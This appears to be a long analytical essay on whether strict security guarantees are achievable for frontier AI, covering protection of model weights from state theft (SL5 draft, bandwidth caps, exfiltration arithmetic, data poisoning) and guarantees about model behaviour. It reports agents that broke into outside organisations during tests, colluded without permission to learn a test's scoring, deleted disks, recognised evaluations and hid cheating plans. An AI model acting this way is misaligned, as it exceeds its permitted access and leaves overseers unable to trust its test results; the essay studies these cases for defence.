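| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The SL5 attacker also has expertise years ahead of anything public, and access to equipment and networks that a state has built up over decades, so the budget is a poor guide to what an attack costs. For example, a state that already has a new way to break into a web browser can use it again for very little, even if buying one would cost $500,000. A company that assumes few attackers would pay that price could therefore underestimate the risk.

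To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 routes to the weights, including bribery, tampered equipment and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It interviewed 32 experts and used their estimates to score how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, on a scale of one to five. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attacker scored above one on the route it protects against. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker attackers but feasible for states.

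These scores are least reliable for state attackers. The experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but disagreed much more about states. RAND suspects that its scores understate the danger, because interviewees from national security agencies reported that most major state operations never become public. Each score also covers a single operation, so an attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance of succeeding than the score indicates.

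SL5 therefore has a detailed threat model but no value for ε, the permitted chance of failure. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) defines SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. That is a much weaker claim than the one-in-a-million limit on the chance of a nuclear weapon detonating in an accident, although testing cannot confirm the nuclear figure.

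### The draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. Their draft, version 0.1, appeared in March 2026. A staging copy from the SL5 Task Force (2026) lists its latest update as 4 June but has the same version number. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and redesigned chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer could have SL5 working within six months of choosing to adopt it.

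The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because their first requirement is an air gap, meaning the network used to develop and run the protected models is not connected to any outside network.

Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, happens there. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely in the wider network, where they can query the model but cannot read the weights.

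Almost every measure has an older model in government security.

| Measure in the draft | Older model | What changes for weights |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | Separate networks for classified work | Training still needs huge amounts of outside data |
| Weight enclaves that run only approved code | A small trusted computing base | An enclave runs far more software than seL4, and the draft requires no proof of it |
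| A hardware limit on outgoing data | Strict formats and limits on covert channels in cross-domain guards | The secret is so large that a slow leak may take months |
| Two encryptors in series from different suppliers | NSA's "Rule of Two" for commercial encryption products | The equipment meets a commercial standard, not NSA's highest |
| Two cleared people present | Two-person integrity for keys | The company does its own vetting |
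| Shielded rooms with locked double entrances | Rooms for highly classified intelligence | The company's own security chief accredits them |
| Armoured or alarmed cables | Protected lines for unencrypted classified traffic | The draft requires them even for encrypted traffic from an enclave |

The two encryptors are meant to protect against a flaw in either one, like the two stronglinks in a nuclear weapon. But the draft counts encryptors as different if different companies make them, so the two could still share a chip or a cryptographic library, just as a guard's filters can share code.

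The rules on people may be the hardest to live with. Every terminal on the air-gapped network must be in a shielded room, which only staff with the highest of five company clearances may enter without an escort. At least two authorised people must be there at all times, without phones or video calls. A researcher working late at night would need a cleared colleague to stay too.

### A terabyte through a narrow pipe

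The limit on outgoing data is the draft's closest approach to a near-worst-case guarantee. Hardware at the edge of the enclave restricts how many bits can leave each second. An attacker who controls every computer inside still cannot exceed it, provided that the hardware works and there is no other way out. If S is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the limit in bits per second and f is the share of the outgoing traffic that the attacker can use, stealing the weights takes:

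8S ÷ (f × B) seconds

For one terabyte of weights and a limit of one megabit per second, with the attacker using the whole connection, this gives:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

An attacker who used the whole connection to steal the weights would block the model's legitimate answers, and somebody would notice. If the attacker hid the weights in 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 25 years. The draft adds monitoring for this reason, but relies on the cap to limit the damage if monitoring fails.

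Attackers can also shorten the time. Many models still work reasonably well with rounded weights, so an attacker might store each weight in four bits instead of 16. The file would then be a quarter of the size, and the attacker could send it out in about 23 days. If a company kept copies of the model in two enclaves, an attacker inside both could send half from each.

Even 93 days is short for an opponent prepared to work for years. Making the theft of a terabyte take at least five years would require a limit of about 51 kilobits per second, slightly slower than an old dial-up modem, assuming the attacker uses the whole connection. Thiergart and colleagues tell each company to choose its own limit based on its model's size and its threat model.

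At six bytes a word, a cap of one megabit per second lets out about 21,000 words of plain text each second, enough for roughly 5,000 people reading at a normal speed. That could be plenty for a research laboratory. A public service with a million people reading at once would need about 192 megabits per second, and at that rate an attacker could extract a terabyte in less than 12 hours. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out.

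The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. A 256-bit key could cross in about a quarter of a millisecond. This is a serious problem because, under the draft, companies would use encrypted drives for transfers too large for the cap. A thief who copies a drive containing the weights needs only its key to read them, so protecting the weights still depends on conventional key custody.

An attacker can also collect the answers that leave an enclave legitimately and use them to train an imitation of the model, a method called distillation. At one megabit per second, an enclave could release about 1.8 billion words a day. The draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, which would save bandwidth and give an imitator less to learn from.

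### Vetting, poisoned data and long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues list three questions with major consequences for the design, and each concerns an assumption that the draft's other measures depend on.

One question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. The draft requires verified interviews and intensive monitoring for the most trusted employees, and considers this the best a company can do without government help. It leaves open how to screen foreign staff to the same standard and how much monitoring states such as California and Illinois would allow. Government contracts, shared intelligence or a new law might help. An official clearance would not guarantee that someone is trustworthy, since John Walker held one while spying for the Soviet Union, but a company that cannot learn what the government knows about an applicant is at a disadvantage. The draft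 also lets the company's own security chief certify the building, so no outside body like NSA can refuse approval.

Another concerns the data that must come in. An attacker can plant text on a public website that teaches a model to misbehave when it later sees a particular phrase. The draft requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automatic screening. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that no known screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker. People can review only what the software flags, or a sample of it. GPT-4's training data reportedly exceeded 10 terabytes. If it were all plain text, one person would need about 13,000 years to read it without a break.

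The air gap therefore stops an attacker from sending commands over the internet but lets in material that the attacker may have written. A poisoned model could sabotage research or help steal its own weights. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, but it has no measures specifically for models that misbehave without an attacker's influence.

The last of the three doubts is whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryptors in a row. Proving the software correct, as Galois is attempting for WireGuard, would resolve part of that doubt, but an attacker could still tamper with the hardware or steal the keys.

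The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves at different sites and requires staff to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. A courier who brings one terabyte a day moves data 93 times as fast as the one-megabit-per-second link. But chips training one model together normally exchange results continuously, so a company might have to train at a single site or invent a method that needs only daily exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues call such a method speculative.

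### A data centre built only to answer questions

A trained model that no longer changes is easier to protect than one still in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centers that only run finished models. Engineers would divide each data center into separate parts connected by data diodes, formally verify the protocols that carry data between the parts, and leave out every feature that isn't needed to run the models.

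A service that answers questions needs an inbound path for the questions and an outbound path for the answers. With a data diode on each, an attacker couldn't send commands in through the outbound path or copy weights out through the inbound one. The attacker could still send stolen weights out among the answers, so the outbound path would also need a data cap or filter.

RAND accepts that such a centre would operate with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a consultant, reach similar choices in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They ask which losses the owner cannot accept before considering particular attacks. Their centre would run intermittently, tolerate delays, have almost no staff on site and strictly control what anyone could carry in. They argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data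 centre brings only limited improvement.

This approach, removing functions until people can understand what is left, made seL4 and nuclear stronglinks possible, but it rules out most of the market. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where a customer might accept slow answers in return for strong protection. RAND also claims that builders could start now with proven technology. Diodes and verified protocols exist, but RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, and nobody will know whether the parts work together until someone builds a centre and attacks it.

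### What standards and companies cover now

Existing standards give developers little help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most common ones rely on defenders being able to inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between chips inside the network, at speeds too high for ordinary inspection tools. The standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that engineers save so that a crash does not destroy months of work. A long training run produces many of these copies, and each one is portable.

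NIST has begun to fill the gap with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft compares AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, then lists threats and basic remedies. The guidance is voluntary. Public comment closed on 25 September 2026.

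The NIST draft covers only the computing environment, and NIST has left buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to a related project. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, break-ins and tampered equipment, so a centre could follow all of Guo and Tomlinson's advice and still be vulnerable to many of the methods an SL5 attacker would use. Guo and Tomlinson also describe centres that fetch outside documents while answering a question, which the SL5 draft would forbid.

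Chip makers offer narrower protection. Their main tool is confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted until it reaches hardware that can prove which software it is running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that a data-centre administrator should not be able to read a customer's weights by ordinary means. It excludes physical attacks, side channels (such as working out a secret from a chip's power use or radio emissions), and faults in the program that runs the model. A state agency would look for these openings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report based on input from 21 experts, judges that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against side channels. Independent researchers can't easily check, because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

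Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect their own memory, even from the computer that controls them. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, that protection partly depends on a separate processor. Thiergart's team also worries about attacks that combine permitted operations. A program might legitimately copy a few numbers from one part of memory to another, but thousands of such steps in the right order could assemble the weights somewhere an attacker can reach them. Chip makers need years to add defences against such attacks, so a developer that wants them by 2028 has to ask for them now.

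Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes confidential computing as one part of its effort to protect weights against "increasingly capable threat actors", and points to RAND's report for examples. It does not say there which attackers the weights can already withstand. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the Task Force warns that acknowledgment in it does not imply endorsement. Neither a stated aim nor help with a draft obliges a developer to reach SL5 by a particular date.

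### Do weights justify the stricter standard?

Weights can have all three features that justify a near-worst-case guarantee. Theft is irreversible because nobody can recall a copied file. Replacing a stolen cryptographic key protects future messages, but training a new model does not make the stolen one less capable. States have strong reasons to want the best models, and RAND notes that advanced intruders usually stay hidden for years. RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time.

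How bad the loss would be depends on the model. If its developer plans to publish the weights, guarding one copy is pointless. If the weights could give an enemy a decisive military advantage or help someone build a biological weapon, the public would bear most of the harm. That strengthens the case for a floor, and it is also why IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security. IAPS also reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, after concluding that the attacker was acting alone. That decision may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company was in a position to question it.

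### Can developers meet it?

The best argument that model weights can be protected against state attackers is the size of the file. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone. RAND adds that most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a company can give them a connection that returns only answers. Neither a cryptographic key nor a diplomatic cable has both advantages. The property to guarantee can also be defined as exactly for weights as for keys.

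But a file's size protects it only while every copy stays behind the cap. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and Chelsea Manning carried classified files out on discs. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though this is likely to become rarer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the newsletter writer elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic uses three cloud companies and several kinds of chip, and that weights are only as safe as the weakest place that holds them. A developer that relies on several cloud companies does not control where its weights are held as the Air Force controls a missile base.

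The know-how behind a model is much harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) finds that useful research ideas are spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation may be enough to pass one on. A 5,000-word description could be sent out in a quarter of a second under the cap of one megabit per second. To keep such ideas from the most capable states, a company might have to restrict travel and remote work and tell researchers only what they need for their own tasks. Securing only the weights would still slow down a rival that stole the ideas, because it would have to pay for training, but the company would lose the lead that the ideas provide.

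Research also changes the software that handles the weights. seL4's developers avoid altering their kernel because each change can take months to verify, while an AI laboratory may want to try many changes to its training code in a week. The draft tries to reduce this conflict by moving most experiments outside the enclave. One suggestion is to have the protected model write only a plan, which a less capable model outside carries out. That might work for some projects, but anyone who wants to retrain the best model or study its internals has to go through testing and signing first.

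Someone also has to pay for this protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would protect AI systems from nearly all attackers and give the government the option of SL5 if that became strategically important. Waiting until then is risky, because later protection cannot recover weights that a state has already copied. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says it thinks developers on the present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

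The stricter standard therefore looks most attainable for a finished model in one building, with fixed software, a slow connection and a few thousand users. It is much less realistic for a model that researchers change every day and millions of people use over the internet. A company could keep its most dangerous model in the first setting and sell access to weaker ones, but it would give up the income from selling access to its best one.

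## Guarantees about a frontier model's own behaviour

An air gap can protect a model's weights from theft, but it does not make the model safe to use. Developers now let models write software, run commands and work for hours with little supervision. Such a model could do harm by making a mistake, being manipulated by an outsider, or pursuing aims that training gave it but nobody intended. Researchers call the effort to make AI behave as people intend "alignment", and an AI's secret pursuit of an unintended aim "scheming".

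A near-worst-case guarantee about behaviour would mean that a model almost never causes a specified kind of harm, whatever inputs it receives and whatever it has learned. AI researchers disagree about whether to aim for a guarantee this strict.

### Yudkowsky's security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they should. He makes his case in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input causes trouble is then:

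10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

A computer given a billion random inputs a second would not reach a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and wants it to fail might find one.

Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from any process that selects for rare states, even without a human enemy behind it. Training can be such a process, because it favours whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers never considered. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda based on a conference of more than 100 people, cites an AI system that exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored instead of solving the problems.

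Yudkowsky contrasts the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia", in which programmers imagine attacks and block them one at a time. An ordinary paranoid might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Someone with a security mindset would store only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. This lowers δ because the system's security no longer depends on the assumption, which might be false, that attackers cannot get the file.

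For advanced AI, Yudkowsky wants designs that do not depend on guesses about how fast a system will improve. A developer could make the system pause after a fixed amount of improvement until a person has checked the result. The developer could also let the system use only methods an operator has approved, since an operator who had to spot and forbid bad methods might react too late.

This argument assumes the three features that justify strictness: an irreversible loss, strong pressure towards rare failures, and failures that ordinary testing would miss. It also assumes that designers can find what the dialogue calls "a simple, solid story" about why the system is secure. Password storage has such a story, but one may be harder to find for a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*,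 the professional calls it "serious business" to build a system so new that its makers must invent their own best practices.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky predicted that AI would almost certainly end humanity. Pope, an alignment researcher, puts the chance of such a disaster at around 5%. He considers computer security a poor guide to machine learning, and says a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values.

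Much of their disagreement is about how training shapes a model. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Pope replies that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and its reward circuits, while AI training adjusts the model's thinking directly. People come to like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward, so he advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He concedes that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward systems whose exact workings they don't know.

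Pope also expects AI systems to be more like people than Yudkowsky thinks they will be, because they learn mostly from human text. He argues that realistic training reaches only a small part of the space of possible minds, and cites researchers who trained an image classifier by adjusting 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. He expects the problems that new capabilities cause for existing alignment methods to be "ordinary engineering challenges".

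Pope therefore mainly disputes the assumption of a capable adversary. If training goes well, the model will not look for a way around its safeguards. He also seems to assume that developers will notice most problems in time to fix them. But his conclusion does not support ordinary standards of evidence, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million limit on the probability of a nuclear detonation in an accident, although the two figures count different things. Even a well-meaning model also has human adversaries, since Song and colleagues report that attackers still routinely get modern systems to break their developers' rules.

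Other critics object to Yudkowsky's evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse him and Nate Soares of relying on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three critics are defending their own AI work against claims that it will destroy the world, but their complaint has some merit. An analogy can suggest that a failure is possible without showing how likely it is. Yet nobody could gather statistics on human extinction, so some of the evidence has to come from theory and smaller failures.

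### Irreversible loss and survivable failures

Most AI research rewards good average performance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs a different standard because it has to show that certain harms will not happen. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of the field, but the remaining 0.1% might include a catastrophe. Navaie proposes that safety claims should require stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

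The known failures of AI agents have been survivable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI models that deleted the contents of hard disks, which is serious for the owner but does not threaten society. Developers can learn from such cases the way aircraft makers learn from crashes. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported broad agreement among experts that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control. Experts disagreed much more about the next several years: some considered a loss of control implausible, and others considered it likely.

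A record of survivable failures is weak evidence about more capable models. Crews kept the nuclear material in early nuclear weapons separate from the rest of the weapon, so accidents with those weapons provided little evidence about the sealed weapons that came next. Similarly, if a model's failures were harmless because it lacked the skill or access to do worse, its successor's failures may not be.

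The severity of a failure also depends on what people connect the model to. A model that drafts letters for someone to read can do much less damage than the same model running a biology laboratory. The case for a near-worst-case guarantee is therefore stronger for some uses than for others, and developers can make such a guarantee less necessary by limiting the model's access.

### Agents that broke into other organisations

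In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models were taking a test of their cyber abilities when they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) adds that systems from Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside organisations during testing. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

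METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the Hugging Face case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Both sides of the argument about security can find support in this case. The agents became capable adversaries without needing to hate anyone. They were pursuing success on a test and found a route that its designers had left open, which fits Yudkowsky's account of selection for rare states. Pope's supporters can reply that the agents behaved as they had been trained to, and that better rewards would have produced different behaviour. The case doesn't settle which side is right about future training, but it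 does show that developers of such agents should include the agents themselves in their threat model.

The two-person rule works because a second person may refuse to take part. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so whatever persuades the first to break a rule may well persuade the second. Copies in different situations do not always act alike, as the roughly 500 agents that did not join show, but a developer who used one copy to watch another could not treat their failures as independent.

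### Passing a test without being safe

According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI connected the incident to OpenAI's own testing. The US Navy and Microsoft had also learned from someone else that their keys had been stolen. A developer that tests thousands of agents at once may be no better at noticing what they are doing than the Navy and Microsoft were at noticing the thefts.

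Failures can also stay hidden because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Let p be the chance that a model does something harmful in a real task, and let r be the share of tests that it recognises and passes for that reason. If its behaviour in the other tests matches its behaviour in real tasks, the tests show a failure rate of:

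(1 − r)p

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is no longer about 3/n but:

3 ÷ ((1 − r)n)

If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, its developer could claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the same results only support a claim of at most one in 100. If it recognises all of them, no number of passed tests would limit the failure rate.

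A developer can look for signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. But Song and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. In one case they cite, a developer trained a model not to write down plans to cheat, and the model learned to conceal the plans instead of abandoning them.

Navaie goes further and suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. That would be true only if deceptive models passed more often than the other models under consideration. If deceptive and safe models pass equally often, a pass does not help a developer tell which it has, so the developer should give the test less weight.

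Harmful behaviour can escape notice even when a model is not hiding anything. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release. They conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Outside checks would help, but they seem to be rare. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and one person classified the papers, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only about 28%.

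### No exact specification and no small core

Frontier AI can therefore have all three features that justify a near-worst-case guarantee, at least in dangerous uses, but it lacks most of the features that would make one achievable.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from aviation and nuclear engineering do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers in those fields write a detailed specification, list the ways each part can fail and show that the design handles them. AI developers train a network on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its abilities may change when someone gives it new tools or trains it further.

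"Behave well" is also much harder to specify than "no program may read another's memory without permission". Song and colleagues point out that some biology protocols serve both medicine and weapons, and that a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A person's wishes change over time and may conflict. People also disagree with each other, a problem Song and colleagues call "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures can settle disputes in ways people accept.

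Developers can specify some narrow properties exactly, such as that an agent never writes to files outside one folder. But they can enforce that rule with the operating system, without relying on the model to obey it.

A frontier model has no small core that engineers could verify in place of the rest. seL4's developers could prove facts about the kernel because its few thousand lines of code controlled everything else. In a neural network, the weights that help it write a poem may also help it write malware. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may also update a model without telling the company that uses it, which would leave the company with evidence about a model it no longer has.

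### Guaranteed safety by design

Some researchers hope to overcome these obstacles by building AI differently. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would prove that a system meets a safety specification or put a firm limit on the probability that it does not. Song and colleagues describe three lines of work in this area.

One approach is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a proof assistant can check. This may work for some skills and not others, just as a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket could write the method down as a program, but could not do the same for how they recognise their own mother. A second approach would build large systems from small verified parts.

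The third uses a world model, a formal description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant. Engineers might define harm as pressure above some limit, describe how valves and temperatures affect pressure, and prove that no permitted command can push the pressure past the limit. This would give a near-worst-case guarantee for the plant as described. If the description left out a reaction between two of the chemicals, the proof would still be valid, but the real plant could explode.

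That risk is manageable where the physics is simple and well known. It is much greater for an AI that advises a government or chats with millions of people, because nobody has a reliable formal description of how people respond to advice. Song and colleagues accept that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave, but think further work might produce useful quantitative limits.

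AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as Google DeepMind's work on the Signal library shows. Verifying the software around a model therefore takes less work, but people still have to decide what to specify and judge whether a world model is complete. Better proof writing helps more when people can check the model's answer directly. Taylor reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science and supplied proofs that anyone can check by computer in minutes. Users of those proofs don't have to trust the model. Most of the work people want from AI, such as medical advice or a business plan, can't be checked this way.

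### Verifying a limiter instead of the model

Engineers could also leave the model unverified and prove properties of a small device that controls what the model can do. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a "rule enforcement module" between an AI and the machinery it operates. The AI can send commands only to this module, which checks each one against rules written by people. If a command breaks a rule, the module substitutes a safe alternative or does nothing. Digital signatures and tamper-resistant hardware are meant to prevent the AI from changing the rules.

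Wang and colleagues assume the opponent is an extremely capable AI that knows every detail of the system and wants to cause a catastrophe. They argue that even this AI could not guess a 256-bit key, since eight billion people, each with a powerful computer, would need about 10⁴⁷ years. That calculation covers only guessing, and an AI of unlimited intelligence would be well placed to find a faster method if one exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but nobody has proved those assumptions.

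Two further assumptions limit the guarantee more in practice. The threat model covers software attacks that target hardware but excludes other attacks on hardware. It also assumes that people can write rules which, if fully enforced, would prevent serious harm to society.

In their example, an AI drives a car. The module needs only a speed reading to enforce a rule such as "never exceed 100 kilometres an hour", but to enforce "never hit a pedestrian" it must know where the pedestrians are, which is a hard problem in machine vision. The module can stay small only if its rules refer to simple measurements. Doing nothing is not always safe, since a car on a bend has to keep steering.

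Song and colleagues raise a related difficulty by citing Ashby's law, the principle from control theory that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. That would rule out a simple module that keeps a frontier model well behaved in every respect. But a simple device can enforce a simple limit. For example, a data diode needs no information about the computers on either side to stop data from flowing backwards.

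Limiters are therefore the most promising source of near-worst-case guarantees for physical actions, such as how far a robot arm can move or how much money an agent can spend in a day. They offer much less protection against text that persuades someone to do harm, because each sentence may satisfy the rules on its own.

### The premises of *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safe and highly capable AI is impossible to guarantee. As AI becomes more powerful, society tolerates fewer errors, but it also becomes harder to check that errors are rare enough. Yao's argument rests on four assumptions:

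- The AI is flexible enough to learn any yes-or-no pattern across a large set of inputs.
- People count it as safe only if someone has proved that no input leads to catastrophic harm.
- The risk of catastrophe never falls when the error rate rises.
- The error rate that society will accept approaches zero as capability grows.

Yao derives several results from these, including that checking an AI's safety is "coNP-complete". For such problems, one bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a system is safe. Trying every input is infeasible, because a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

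The result concerns the systems that are hardest to check, and engineers can choose to build easier ones. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it is correct, yet seL4's developers proved their kernel correct because they wrote it with a proof in mind. Today's frontier models were not designed that way, so Yao's worry is reasonable for them, but it does not necessarily apply to all AI.

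Yao also calculates that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems, and compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target. This would be decisive if developers picked systems at random. But a deliberate search can find things that a random one would miss, just as anyone can write down a whole number even though whole numbers take up zero length on the number line. Whether developers find a safe system depends on where training leads, which the calculation does not cover.

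The third assumption fails for one of Yao's definitions of error, the share of inputs on which the AI does any harm. Suppose one model gives slightly rude answers to 1,000 of a million inputs, while another releases a pathogen in response to one of them and is harmless on the rest. The second model has an error rate 1,000 times lower but is far more dangerous.

The fourth assumption is closer to ordinary practice. Yao borrows a rule under which the permitted frequency of an accident, F, falls as the number of deaths, N, rises. In its simplest form:

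F × N ≤ k

If society accepts an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, k is 0.01. With the same k, an accident that killed all eight billion people would be acceptable once in 800 billion years. The limit never reaches zero, because the number of people is finite, but testing could not show that a system met it. Yao's mathematical claim is therefore too strong, but the practical conclusion still holds.

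The choices Yao offers at the end are sensible even without the proofs. Developers can limit AI's capabilities, accept a risk they cannot measure, or look for kinds of safety that do not depend on checking behaviour against a specification.

### A trial safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to write a safety case with a numerical limit on risk. They imagined that RobotCorp makes robots to work beside people in factories and laboratories, and that its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million.

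The team divided this allowance among the possible causes.

| Cause of harm | Permitted chance over three months | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent, through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in detail, but most evidence not yet gathered |
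| Scheming by the agent, through other company systems | No figure | Outline only |

The first three rows already add up to the total of one in 10,000, so any risk in the last row would push the sum above it unless the team reduced one of the others. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not derive the one-in-10,000 figure from anything and have not assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

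The most useful part of the case is its threat model, in which the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many separate changes. RobotCorp would run several kinds of automatic checks on computers that the agent cannot alter. Two people would review every safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation of it. Physical limits on the robots would reduce the harm if bad code got through.

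The team first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed for harmful scheming, but found serious gaps in it. The tests were less realistic than real use and included no measures against a model that deliberately underperformed. In two of the five stealth tasks, the comparison with human performance showed the opposite of what the argument needed. The argument also relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not get with the model.

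Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on its safeguards. They do not claim that the agent is safe to use now.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

RobotCorp could try to support its claim by testing alone. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below one in 10,000 would take:

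3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 trials without a failure

Each trial is a three-month deployment, so the tests would add up to 7,500 years of operation. If one trial ended in unacceptable harm, RobotCorp would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The one-in-40,000 limit for scheming would require 120,000 trials without a failure.

The trials would also have to be representative. RobotCorp counts harm over the whole lifetime of its robots, so a three-month trial would miss a fault that first injured someone years later. Evaluation awareness would make the trials less representative still. If the agent recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well in those, the company would need 300,000 trials to get 30,000 informative ones.

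Independence is the hardest condition to meet. RobotCorp could collect all the evidence in one quarter by persuading 30,000 companies to run the agent at the same time, but every company would be using the same weights. If the agent became dangerous only after a widely used piece of software changed, all 30,000 trials might be clean in one quarter and many might fail in the next. The trial case also allows RobotCorp to update the agent during the three months, provided that it tests each new version before the agent may add code again, but after each update the earlier trials would be evidence about a different system.

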